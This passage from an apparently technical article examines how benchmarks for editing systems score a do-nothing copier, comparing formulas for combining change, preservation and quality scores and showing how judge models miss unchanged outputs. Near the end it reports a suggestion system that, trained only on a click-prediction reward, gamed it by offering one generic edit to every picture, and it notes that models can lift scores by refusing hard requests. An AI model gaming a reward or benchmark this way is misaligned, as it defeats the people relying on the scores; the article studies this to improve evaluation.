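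| Hindi | 44.5 | 34.4 | +23% | 0.5% |
| Marathi | 26.1 | 36.5 | −40% | 12.2% |
| Tamil | 43.4 | 54.5 | −26% | 29.1% |
| Malayalam | 31.1 | 37.8 | −22% | 30.8% |

Doing nothing wins on three of the four. But CometKiwi, a neural metric that compares a translation with its source and needs no reference, rated the systems above the unedited translation in 11 of 12 comparisons. (Its scores for the unedited text cover only some of the items, so the comparison is approximate.)

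Kanojia and colleagues attribute the conflict to how the references were made. People produced them by correcting the machine translation, so the references resemble it. One of the three systems, sarvam-t, isn't given the existing translation and translates the source from scratch. It has the best CometKiwi score in all four languages but the worst TER score in every language except Hindi.

A negative gain can therefore mean that the system damaged the translation or that it wrote a different good one. References from translators who never saw the machine's version would help distinguish these cases. Even in Malayalam, people changed about 69% of the translations, so a system that made the same corrections would easily beat the unedited translation. Kanojia and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the unedited translation "cannot be beaten" where people often left it alone.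 None of the three systems had trained on the benchmark's 61,032 examples, and doing so would teach them to edit less.

### The I-measure in grammar correction

In 2015 Mariano Felice and Ted Briscoe proposed the I-measure, for "improvement," because the usual grammar scores could not show that a system had made a text worse. It starts from a weighted accuracy in which each edit, right or wrong, counts twice as much as a word left alone. In a text of 100 words with 10 errors, a copier has a weighted accuracy of 0.90. An editor that corrects 4 errors and spoils 1 good word has

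(2 × 4 + 89) / (2 × 5 + 89 + 6) = 97/105 ≈ 0.924

When an editor scores higher than the copier, its I-measure is the ordinary rescaled gain, here (0.924 − 0.90) / 0.10 ≈ 0.24. When it scores lower, the I-measure is its score divided by the copier's, minus 1. An editor that corrects 4 errors and spoils 4 good words has a weighted accuracy of 94/108 ≈ 0.870, so its I-measure is 0.870/0.90 − 1 ≈ −0.03, while its error reduction rate would be 0.

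The second formula keeps the worst possible score at −1, which avoids results like Finley's −2.38, but it puts gains and losses on different scales. Here, a rise of 0.05 above the copier adds 0.5 to the score, while a drop of 0.05 below it subtracts less than 0.06. Averaging I-measures over sentences would therefore give an erratic editor too high a score, so it is safer to compute the score once from the counts for the whole test set.

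The I-measure never became standard. In 2015, Courtney Napoles and colleagues compared several metrics with people's rankings of grammar correction systems and found that the I-measure had almost no correlation with those rankings. It favours systems that change very little, whereas people often accept a few bad edits if there are many good ones. Researchers now mostly report GLEU or F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. F0.5 gives a copier 0 but, like F1, can't be negative.

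### Signal-to-distortion improvement in speech separation

A speech separation system receives a recording of several people talking at once and returns each voice on its own. The signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) compares the energy of the wanted voice with the energy of everything else in the output, in decibels:

SDR = 10 × log₁₀(energy of the wanted voice / energy of the rest)

The improvement is the output's SDR minus that of the untouched mixture. If two people talk equally loudly, the mixture has an SDR of 0 decibels for each voice. If the leftover sound in an output has a tenth of the voice's energy, the output's SDR is 10 decibels, so the improvement is also 10 decibels.

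The gain in SDR is not divided by the largest possible gain, because a perfect output has an infinite SDR. But the decibel scale is logarithmic, so the gain still reflects the share of unwanted energy removed. If the wanted voice is intact, that share is 1 − 10^(−*G*/10) for an improvement of *G* decibels, which is 90% for 10 decibels and 99% for 20.

Subtracting the mixture's score from the output's score makes results more comparable across recordings. When one of two speakers is 5 decibels louder, the unprocessed mixture scores +5 dB for that voice and −5 dB for the other. With three equally loud speakers, it scores about −3 dB for each. Most current papers report a scale-invariant version, SI-SDR improvement, which a system can't raise just by changing the volume.

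The method does not work on a recording with a single speaker and no noise. The input is already perfect, so a copy gains nothing and any alteration counts as an infinite loss. These recordings are the no-change items in speech separation and need a separate score.

### Predicting what happens when a gene is changed

Biologists raise or lower the activity of chosen genes in living cells and measure how thousands of other genes respond. A model that predicted the response could replace some of these experiments. Many genes hardly respond, so a prediction of no change can already be close to the measured result.

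*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025, *Nature Methods*) tested seven deep learning models. The first dataset came from an experiment that activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the other 62, and the test was repeated for five random divisions of the pairs. A no-change baseline predicted the activity seen in untreated cells, and an additive baseline summed the separate effects of the two genes. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline.

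They then looked for interactions, where a gene pair's effect differs from the sum of the two genes' separate effects. They found 5,035 among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. No model was better at predicting these interactions than the no-change baseline.

A baseline that predicts no change can still identify some interactions. Its prediction differs most from the sum of the separate effects when those effects are large, so it in effect predicts that large effects cancel each other. More than half of the real interactions were of roughly that kind, with a combined effect smaller than the sum. The baseline can't identify pairs that reinforce each other, but the models rarely predicted those either and were seldom right when they did.

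For single genes that were not altered in the training data, no deep model consistently beat a different trivial baseline, which predicts the average of all the altered cells in that data, whichever gene is in question. Earlier papers had compared their models with a baseline that predicts no change. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which presents one of the seven models, does this, as does *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*. A model can beat the no-change baseline by learning only how altered cells differ from untreated ones in general. *Systema* found on ten datasets that simple averages did about as well as established methods. Workshop slides from EMBL (2025), where Huber works, present *Systema*'s remedy, which is to compare predictions with the average altered cell.

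The main reply is *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, which attributes the poor results largely to the metrics. According to the slides, it proposes choosing metrics that separate a positive control from a negative one. A positive control is a prediction known to be good, such as a repeat of the experiment, and a negative control is known to be uninformative. If a metric gives both nearly the same score, a model has almost no room to show an advantage. *Diversity by Design* (2025) likewise argues that some metrics reward predicting the average, and recommends measures that account for which genes really respond.

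This is a fair objection, though Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated their tests of gene pairs with other metrics and other selections of genes, and got the same overall result. Later work hasn't settled the matter. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets. The best overall was a fairly simple method, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used a catalogue of known gene functions. The study also found that the winner by precision, a common metric, changed in 86.7% of tests when the number of genes considered rose from 50 to the maximum. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says that "the jury is still out."

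Subtracting the baseline can make poor predictions look accurate. Many of these studies subtract the average untreated cell from both the prediction and the measurement, then correlate the two differences. If the untreated cells happen to show too little activity for some gene, both differences for that gene come out too high, and this shared error inflates the correlation. *Spurious correlation inflates performance in single-cell perturbation prediction* found that this can make uninformative methods look good, especially when there are few untreated cells. Using separate groups of untreated cells for the two subtractions would remove the shared error.

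### Where the ratio misleads

The less room there is above the baseline, the noisier the ratio. If a system corrects *C* words and spoils *S*, and *R* words needed a change, a rough 95% margin of error for its error reduction rate is

±2 × √(*C* + *S*) / *R*

Suppose the spelling corrector raised accuracy on 1,000 words from 90% to 92% by fixing 30 words and spoiling 10. Its score is 20%, plus or minus 13 points. If only 20 words had been misspelled instead of 100, and the corrector had fixed 6 and spoiled 2, its score would still be 20%, but plus or minus 28 points. Errors in real text tend to cluster, which makes the true margins wider.

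The published Korean scores are all consistent with a test set in which only 126 words need changing. If so, the lookup table's lead over ÚFAL, 6.35% to −2.38%, amounts to 11 words. MultiLexNorm2026 gives the five newer languages half the weight in its overall ranking, so Korean counts for a tenth of the total.

Averaging ratios makes this worse. In the following invented example, a system edits two documents:

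| Document | Copier | System | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly clean | 98 | 96 | −100% |
| Full of errors | 50 | 90 | +80% |
| Average of the two gains | | | −10% |
| Total gain divided by total room | | | +73% |

The system lost 2 points on one document and gained 40 on the other, yet the average of the two ratios is negative. Within a test set, it is better to add up the gains, add up the room for improvement, and then divide once. Across languages or datasets, averaging the ratios is defensible if each is meant to count equally, but the table should also show the separate results. A document with no errors has no room for improvement, so its ratio is undefined and can't be included in an average of ratios.

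A system can also beat the unchanged input on one metric and do worse on another. On the Hindi translations, the model tiny-aya-fire scored slightly better than the unchanged input on chrF++, which measures overlapping character sequences (55.5 to 55.4), but worse on TER, where lower is better (46.7 to 44.5). Pass marks based on a gain have the same problem. For example, the speech-editing rule accepts any rise in two quality scores as successful noise removal, but those scores may not reflect a change in the speaker's voice.

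### When subtraction is enough

To compare systems on the same test set, it is enough to subtract the copier's score from each system's score, or to print the copier's score in the table. Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain doesn't change the ranking, and it encourages readers to compare percentages based on very different amounts of room for improvement. Subtraction also suits metrics with no finite perfect score, such as SDR. Division is useful when test sets differ in how much needs changing, as the Thai and Indonesian posts do, provided that each has enough room for improvement to give a stable ratio.

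A gain score cannot replace separate scores for words fixed and words spoiled when some mistakes do more harm than others. A corrector that fixes 30 words and spoils 10 has the same gain as one that fixes 20 and spoils none. The first may be better for cleaning up a million social media posts before a search, because it finds more of the errors. Most people would want the second for a contract, but they can choose it only if the benchmark reports both numbers.

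## Combining change, preservation and quality into one score

Separate scores for change, preservation and quality often rank the same systems differently, so most benchmarks combine them into a single number to produce one ranking. Depending on the formula, a system that returns its input unchanged can rank last or near the top.

### Six formulas on the hundred emails

In the email example, the copier scores 0 for target success and 100 for both preservation and quality, while the good editor scores 85, 85 and 90. There are six common ways to combine three such scores:

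- The *arithmetic mean* adds them and divides by three.
- The *geometric mean* multiplies them and takes the cube root.
- The *harmonic mean* divides three by the sum of their reciprocals.
- The *product* multiplies them as fractions of 1.
- The *minimum* keeps the lowest and ignores the other two.
- A *gate* gives 0 unless every score reaches a threshold. In the table, the threshold is 50 and a system that passes gets its arithmetic mean.

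| Formula | Copier | Random formal email | Timid editor | Good editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 66.7 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 86.7 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 46.4 | 44.1 | 86.6 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 86.6 |
| Product | 0 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 65.0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 10 | 10 | 85 |
| Gate at 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86.7 |

Only the arithmetic mean gives the copier any credit. Changing the weights only partly helps, because a copier that fails on target success but gets full marks elsewhere still receives all the remaining weight. *CREval* (2026), an image-editing benchmark, weights instruction following, visual consistency and visual quality 4:4:2, so an unchanged picture with zero for the first and full marks for the other two would get 60 out of 100. Under the 2:4:4 weighting it tries for comparison, the same picture would get 80.

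The other formulas differ in how much they respond to improvements in real systems. If the good editor's quality rises from 90 to 95, its arithmetic mean goes up by 1.7 points and its product by 3.6, but its minimum stays at 85. If the timid editor makes 40 emails formal instead of 10, its product rises from 8.6 to 34.2, but the gate still gives it 0. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, so the two always rank systems in the same order when they use the same three numbers. However, the good editor's product of 65 sounds mediocre, while its geometric mean of 86.6 sounds good.

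If every score is either pass or fail, the last five formulas all give 1 to an output that passes everything and 0 to any other, as joint success does for edited speech.

### A copier that scores slightly above zero

In practice, a copier's target success is rarely exactly 0, because classifiers make mistakes and some test items need no change. The formulas react very differently to a few undeserved points. The copier below has full marks for preservation and quality:

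| Copier's target success | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Product or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 67.0 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 68.3 | 36.8 | 13.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 70.0 | 46.4 | 25.0 | 10 |

The geometric mean rises steeply near zero. If one unchanged output in a hundred is wrongly counted as a success, the copier scores 21.5. Adding criteria makes this worse. With four criteria instead of three, a copier with a target success of 5 scores 47.3. The harmonic mean is safer because, with three criteria, it can never exceed three times the lowest score.

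This is why the copier that Krishna and colleagues ran on formality data got a geometric mean of 33.3, although their classifier accepted only 5.2% of its sentences as formal. Its similarity to the references was 80.1 and its fluency 88.4, so the calculation is

(5.2 × 80.1 × 88.4)^(1/3) ≈ 33.3

Multiplying the same three numbers as fractions gives less than 4%. When a copier was run on Shakespeare and tweets, which are much easier to tell apart, a classifier that chooses among eleven styles accepted 0.1% of the copies. The geometric mean would still be almost 9.

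Rating scales that start at 1 cause the same trouble. On a scale from 1 to 5, the worst score for target success is 1, so an unchanged picture that gets 5 on the other two scores has a geometric mean of 2.9, or 58% of full marks. Converting the lowest rating to 0 before combining the scores removes the problem, as KRIS-Bench does when it reports its scores.

### Why ABACUS multiplies

*ABACUS* (Lassoued, Loesch and Audigier, 2026) tests image editors on requests that involve exact numbers, such as "add three boats" or "change four of the cows into sheep". It has 10,944 such instructions for 3,845 photographs. Software finds every object before and after the edit and works out which ones the editor kept, added, removed or transformed, so no judge model rates the result.

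Each edit gets three scores from 0 to 1. *Count fidelity* compares the number of objects added, *d*, with the number requested, *K*:

count fidelity = 2 × min(*d*, *K*) / (*d* + *K*)

*Original-category conservation* is the share of existing objects of the same kind that survived. *Scene consistency* covers everything outside the added objects. It is the harmonic mean of two measures, one of whether the background has moved and one of whether it looks different.

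Suppose the instruction is to add four boats to a harbour that already has five. The editor adds three and paints over one of the originals. Count fidelity is 6/7, or 0.86, conservation is 4/5, or 0.8, and scene consistency is 0.9. The score is the product, 0.86 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.62, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 0.85.

The same template works for removals and changes. A change counts only if the new object is where the old one was, so an editor gets no credit for deleting a cow on the left and painting a sheep on the right.

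An editor that returns the photograph untouched scores 0 for count fidelity and 1 for the other two. Lassoued and colleagues report that its arithmetic mean would be 0.667, against 0.684 for the best real model, and they chose the product for this reason. Working out the mean for the rest of their leaderboard makes the case stronger still:

| Editor | Count fidelity | Scene consistency | Conservation | Arithmetic mean | Product |
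|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Step1X-Edit | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| BAGEL | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

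Ranked by arithmetic mean, an editor that returns its input unchanged ties with Gemini for second place and easily beats the other five models. Ranking by the minimum score would also have put this editor last, but count fidelity is the lowest score in every row, so the minimum would always have equaled count fidelity, and damage to the picture would not have affected it.

The product has its own drawbacks. A score of 0.31 looks like near-total failure, even though the geometric mean of its three factors is 0.68. A single factor of 0 also makes the whole score 0, however high the others are. This would happen if the harbour had only one boat and the editor painted over it while adding four perfect new ones, because conservation would be 0. If the harbour had ten boats, losing one would lower the score by only a tenth. Lassoued and colleagues intend a loss to weigh more when there are few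 originals, but most users probably wouldn't call the first edit worthless.

Their scores agree fairly well with people's. On 600 edited images, the rank correlation between the product and the overall human rating was 0.88. They also report the share of edits that pass a simple gate, which requires exactly the right count. Seedream passes on 43% of edits and BAGEL on 9%, and the seven models rank in the same order as in the table. This gate also rejects an editor that does nothing, but it would pass one that got the count right and ruined the background.

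### Combining before averaging

A benchmark can combine the three scores of each output and then average over the test set (per-item aggregation), or average each score first and then combine the averages (corpus-level aggregation). The order matters for every formula except the arithmetic mean.

A system could return half of the hundred emails unchanged and replace the other half with random formal emails. It would never make an email formal while preserving its meaning, yet it would average 50 for target success, 55 for preservation and 100 for quality.

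| Formula | Averages combined | Each output combined, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Geometric mean | 65.0 | 23.2 |
| Harmonic mean | 62.3 | 12.5 |
| Product | 27.5 | 5.0 |
| Minimum | 50.0 | 5.0 |

For two scores *x* and *y*, the two orders differ by exactly the covariance, which measures whether the scores rise and fall together across the outputs:

average of *xy* = (average of *x*) × (average of *y*) + covariance of *x* and *y*

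Combining the averages understates the system when the same outputs do well on both scores, because the covariance is then positive. When different outputs do well on each score, the covariance is negative and combining the averages overstates the system, most extremely for a mixture of two trivial systems.

Krishna and colleagues built such a mixture to test how style transfer researchers combined their scores. It copied 40% of the informal sentences and replaced the rest with random formal ones, a proportion that they tuned on separate data. They compared it with the two best earlier systems, UNMT and DLSM, and with their own system, STRAP. The fifth column below is a calculation from the first three:

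| System | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean of averages | Product of averages | Average of per-sentence products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 20.4 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 44.4 | 45.5 |

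The mixture never transfers any style, yet it scores slightly higher than both earlier systems on the geometric mean of the averages. Krishna and colleagues therefore proposed the measure in the last column, which multiplies accuracy, similarity and fluency for each sentence. Accuracy and fluency are each 1 or 0 and similarity is a fraction, so a sentence that passes both checks scores its similarity, and any other sentence scores 0. The mixture drops to 7.3 on this measure, well below UNMT's 20.0 and DLSM's 18.6.

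The fifth column shows that the order of the steps made the difference, and that replacing the geometric mean with a product would have changed nothing. The last two columns are close for the three real systems because a sentence that succeeds on one criterion is about as likely as any other to succeed on the rest. For the mixture, the score drops by almost two thirds.

The mixture keeps 7.3 points mostly because embedding similarity is rarely 0. Its random sentences average about 11 in similarity to the reference, and nearly all of them pass the other two checks. A benchmark could remove most of this credit by counting similarities below a threshold as 0.

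On a second dataset, for imitating Shakespeare, the mixture's geometric mean of 51.6 beat UNMT's 50.8 but not DLSM's 53.5. It again scored far lower on the per-sentence measure, at 4.1 against UNMT's 14.6 and DLSM's 16.3. Only 5 of the 23 papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed combined the scores at all, so the fault had not yet distorted many published rankings, but it mattered because researchers were starting to want a single number.

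Six years later, the *ABACUS* leaderboard computes the product of count fidelity, scene consistency and conservation for each edit, but its published score is the product of the three averages. Lassoued and colleagues explain that multiplying the averages lets readers trace any difference between editors to the columns printed beside the score.

Multiplying the averages of the three factors can give an editor a positive score even if every edit fails. An editor that returned half the photographs untouched, and on the other half produced the exact count but ruined everything else, would average 0.5 on all three factors. Its leaderboard score would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, above Step1X-Edit and BAGEL. If it copied two thirds of the photographs, it would score 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.148, also above FLUX.1 Kontext. If the factors were multiplied for each edit before averaging, both scores would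 be 0.

No simple program could do quite this well, so the figures are an upper limit on what the mixture could gain. A blank picture removes every boat when the request was to remove two, and an editor that destroys the scene cannot change objects in place. Nothing suggests that any of the seven models behaves like the mixture.

For real editors, multiplying the three overall averages probably makes the score too low rather than too high. Lassoued and colleagues publish the three factors for each combination of operation and difficulty. Multiplying the factors within each of these nine groups, then averaging the results weighted by group size, gives Seedream 0.33 instead of 0.31, because all three factors are lower on harder requests. The simplest fix is to report the average of the per-edit products next to the three columns. This score would no longer equal the product of the columns,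 but readers could tell from the size of the difference whether the same edits succeed on all three.

### The overall score in GEdit-Bench

GEdit-Bench is a widely used image-editing benchmark of 606 requests based on ones that people had posted online. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Step1X-Edit*, released it with an editing model of that name. They took the scoring from Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, who had a judge model give several marks from 0 to 10 under two headings. For an edit, semantic consistency covers whether the editor made the change and whether it avoided changing anything else. Perceptual quality covers how natural the picture looks and how free it is of defects. The overall score of a picture is

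√(lowest consistency mark × lowest quality mark)

The minimum inside the root is the main safeguard against copying. An unchanged photograph might get 0 for making the change, 10 for avoiding other changes, and 9 for both quality marks, so its overall score is √(0 × 9) = 0. A beautiful picture unrelated to the original also scores 0 overall, because it gets 0 for avoiding other changes.

Replacing that minimum with an average removes the protection. MultiEditBench, which *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026) uses for instructions that ask for two to five edits at once, averages the two consistency marks and then takes the same square root. The unchanged photograph would have a consistency of 5 and an overall score of √(5 × 9) ≈ 6.7 out of 10. An editor whose pictures were equally good would get the same score if it earned half marks both for making the change and for limiting it. The rubric reserves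 the top mark for "a minimal yet effective edit", so a strict judge might refuse it to an unchanged picture, but the score would then depend on how the judge reads that phrase.

Liu and colleagues don't state whether they combine the scores before or after averaging, but their results fit the safer order, which is to combine first. AnyEdit averages 3.05 for consistency and 5.88 for quality. The square root of their product is 4.24, but its reported overall score is 2.85. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 7.94 and the reported score is 7.49. Averaging the square roots for each image can never give more than the square root of the product of the averages. It gives much less when a model fails completely on some images and does well on others, as weak editors tend to. *SketchAssist* (2025), which applies the same protocol to sketches, states the order: take the minimum marks, combine them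 for each image, then average over the test set.

A model can still raise its score by refusing hard requests, because GEdit-Bench leaves refused items out of that model's average. Liu and colleagues therefore also report results for the 434 English requests that every model answered. This makes the comparison fair but does not penalise refusals. Counting refusals as 0 would penalise them, including those made on safety grounds.

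*UnicEdit-10M* (2025) criticises the consistency score in *VIEScore* as insensitive to unintended changes. It scores preservation separately and takes the geometric mean of all the scores that apply to a task. A 0 on any of them marks the edit as failed, so an unchanged picture gets 0 overall if the judge gives it 0 for following the instruction. If the judge is slightly generous and gives it 1 out of 10 for following the instruction, and 10 each for preservation and quality, the picture gets 4.6 overall, compared with 3.2 under the *VIEScore* formula.

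### Harmonic means for edited and steered models

Researchers who edit facts inside language models often use the harmonic mean, following *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced the ROME method and the CounterFact test. After changing a fact to a false one, the test measures three things:

- *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one.
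- The *paraphrase score* is the same share for reworded questions.
- The *neighbourhood score*, or specificity, is the share of questions about similar subjects for which the model still prefers the true answer.

Some invented scores show how the formula treats the two ways of failing. An unedited model might score 5, 5 and 95, with the 5s coming from the few cases where it already prefers the false answer. Its harmonic mean is 7.3, and its arithmetic mean is 35. A method that makes the model give the new answer to almost everything might score 100, 100 and 5, which gives a harmonic mean of 13.6 and an arithmetic mean of 68.3. A good method that scores 95, 90 and 75 gets about 86 with either mean.

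*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still uses these scores and reports the combined score beside the separate ones. The study repeated the same edit in more and more layers of a model and stopped at six layers, when the CounterFact scores began to show clear failures.

Pooling all the test questions into one accuracy score has the same effect as an arithmetic mean. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared four editing methods with an unedited model on RippleEdits. When they scored generated text, the unedited model beat all four methods, with 54.3% against 53.7% for the best method on one language model and 56.2% against 54.2% on another. Some questions test whether the model has forgotten anything, and an unedited model answers all of these correctly by design.

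Singh's results on the same test show how much the ranking depends on the formula. His combined score put the unedited model slightly ahead of both ROME and WISE. The harmonic mean of his separate scores for propagation and preservation would be 0.076 for the unedited model, 0.087 for WISE and 0.129 for ROME, which moves the unedited model from first to last. Yet ROME's preservation score was less than a third of the unedited model's. Someone who needs the rest of the model intact would reasonably prefer no edit, so the harmonic mean isn't simply correct either.

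*AxBench* (2025) tests ways of steering language models, which means altering a model's internal activity as it writes so that a chosen concept appears in the text. A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0. An unsteered model that writes a fluent, relevant answer without the concept therefore scores 0.

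With such a coarse scale, an answer can get only five overall scores: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The judge gives 1 for a concept that appears only minimally or awkwardly. A fluent and relevant answer with the concept clumsily dropped in therefore gets

3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5

That score is three quarters of the maximum for steering that, like a timid edit, changes little. Multiplying the three ratings, each as a fraction of its maximum, would give it half. A follow-up study, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), plots the concept ratings separately from the combined scores, so readers can see when a good overall score includes a weak concept rating.

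### Separate scores and their trade-off

Any formula for combining the scores sets how much preservation a given amount of target success is worth. If the two scores are multiplied, a system that gets 0.9 on one and 0.4 on the other ties with a system that gets 0.6 on both. The people using the systems didn't choose that trade-off and may disagree with it.

Liu and colleagues asked 55 people to rank edits by four models. On the requests that all four models had answered, Gemini had the lowest overall score based on GPT-4.1's marks (6.48) but the highest rating from people (7.11). Doubao was second by the automatic score (7.14) and last with people (6.32). Liu and colleagues attribute Gemini's high rating to how well it preserved people's identity. If they are right, the participants gave preservation more weight than the scoring formula does, although errors in GPT-4.1's marks could produce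 the same reversal.

A single score also hides a system's strengths and weaknesses. *VIBE* (Alekseenko, Gordeev et al., 2026) presents a small, fast image editor that ranks third of eleven on GEdit-Bench, with an overall score of 6.81. It ranks second for semantic consistency (7.91) but seventh for picture quality (6.33). FLUX.1 Kontext has a lower overall score (6.00), with lower consistency (6.52) but higher quality (7.38). Someone making quick drafts might choose VIBE, while someone preparing pictures for print might choose another editor.

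Alekseenko and colleagues trained their editor without a combined score. They trained it on pairs of outputs, using a pair only if one output both followed the instruction better and looked better. They rejected weighted sums and geometric means because a model can raise a single number by improving one quality at the other's expense, and they report more balanced gains without a combined score. Their rule works for picking training pairs but can't rank a whole leaderboard, because neither output wins when each is better on one quality. For example, an unchanged photograph often looks better than an edit but follows the instruction less well.

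Many systems have a setting that raises one score while lowering another, and choosing that setting by a single combined score hides the alternatives. STRAP, for example, can generate text with more or less randomness. On the formality data, more randomness raised style accuracy from 67.7 to 76.8 but lowered similarity from 72.5 to 62.9 and fluency from 90.4 to 77.4, so the combined score fell from 45.5 to 38.3. Between Shakespeare and tweets, the same change raised the combined score from 8.7 to 13.9, because accuracy had been very low and more than doubled. A developer who saw only the combined scores would know which setting scored higher in each case but not why, and couldn't predict which would suit a third pair of styles.

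Separate averages can't expose a mixture, which is a serious weakness. In the formality results, the mixture's scores of 58.9, 38.9 and 89.1 look like those of an ordinary system with good fluency and modest skill at the rest. A benchmark should publish both the separate scores and a combined score for each item, on which the mixture does badly.

Plotting target success against preservation also helps, if the plot includes the copier and the random system. The average scores of any mixture of the two lie on the straight line between them, so a system on or below that line does no better on these two scores than a mixture. On the formality data, the line runs from the copier's 5.2% accuracy and 80.1 similarity to about 95% and 11 for the random sentences. At UNMT's accuracy of 78.5%, a mixture would have a similarity of about 24, while UNMT has 49.1. UNMT was therefore far better than a mixture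 at changing style while keeping meaning. It lost to one on the geometric mean only because its fluency was 52.5, while the mixture returned human-written sentences.

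## Judges and training rewards that miss an unchanged output

Multiplying each output's scores together gives a copier 0 only if its score for making the change is 0. In many benchmarks a judge model gives that score, and if the judge mistakes an untouched photograph for an edited one, no formula can correct the error. The risk grows when developers use the judge's ratings as a training reward, because the system can then learn to copy.

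### Changes too small to see

*DLEBench* (Hong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image editors on 1,889 requests to change small objects, such as one person's scarf in a crowd. Most of these objects fill less than 1% of the picture. In a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, an object that fills 0.5% is about 72 pixels square, and a judge that overlooks it can't tell whether it changed.

Four people rated a sample of the outputs and agreed closely with one another. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them least when it judged the whole pictures without help. It agreed more when it had tools for zooming in, enlarging details and finding the pixels that differ between the source and the output. It agreed most when a person had drawn a box around the object and it saw only that part of the source, the output and a correct reference. Hong and colleagues used real editors' outputs and did not include unchanged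 copies of the source, so the results don't show how often the unaided judge would pass an unchanged picture.

This benchmark rates instruction following and visual consistency from 1 to 4, rescales each score to 0–100 and averages them. An untouched picture should get 0 for instruction following and 100 for consistency, for an average of 50, which already beats seven of the ten editors. If the judge mistakenly rated instruction following one step higher, as "wrong action" (2) instead of "localization failure" (1), the average would be 66.7, above the best editor's 65.6.

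Judges also make such mistakes at random. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) had five judges rate 1,196 image edits from 1 to 10 on several criteria, and repeated some of the ratings under the same conditions. Between runs, the rating for following the instruction moved by roughly 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and roughly 1.4 for Gemini 3.5, but only about 0.2 for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5. With one of the noisier judges, a low pass mark would let some unchanged copies through by chance.

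### Judges that go by the words

A judge that sees only the output has to guess what changed. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers removed an essential part of an object from a photograph and asked models whether the part was visible. After reasoning, one 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly on only 29% of the edited pictures. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity distinguished edited from original pictures far better, but it may have detected traces of the editing software rather than the missing part.

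If a judge reports parts that an object usually has, even when they are missing, it will fail an editor that correctly removed one. It may also pass an unchanged copy when the request was to add a missing part, such as a bicycle's saddle. Either mistake narrows the gap between the scores of a good editor and a copier.

Text in the prompt can also sway the rating. When Huang and colleagues added an invented majority opinion, all five judges raised their ratings on all three criteria, although the pictures were the same. Calling the second picture "the edited image" in the prompt is a milder claim of the same sort, and it is false when that picture is an unchanged copy. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested how far models rely on what they have already read and written by replacing a picture with an unrelated one. A large Qwen3 model detected the swap in only 35.6% of cases and otherwise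 continued as if the first picture were still there.

*SpeechEditBench* gives its emotion judge the output recording, a transcript and a list of possible emotions, but not the editing instruction, so the instruction's wording can't bias the judge toward the requested emotion. It does tell its style judge which style to look for. Neither prompt asks for a comparison with the source recording, so neither judge can detect that the voice is unchanged.

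### One suggestion for every photograph

An automatic judge can also give high ratings to a constant output. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system that looks at a user's picture and suggests further edits. As a stress test, its developers trained a version only to raise its score from a model that rates how likely people are to click a suggestion. The average score rose by 0.31 after 30 training steps, 1.25 after 80 and 2.46 after 160. By then, 99.9% of the suggestions also appeared for other pictures, and the system was offering essentially one generic edit to everyone.

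Only 0.1% of the suggestions in a list were redundant, so a search for repeats within each list would have found almost none of the repetition, which was across pictures. The developers now count reuse across pictures, and the full system adds two rewards, one for diversity and one based on how predictable a suggestion is to a language model. With all the rewards, training no longer increases reuse, which was 57.3% before this training and 54.3% after it.

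Benchmark builders can check for this fault by pairing each output with another item's input and having the judge rate it again. If the ratings hardly fall, they depend little on the input, and a constant output could score well.

### Asking what changed before asking how good it is

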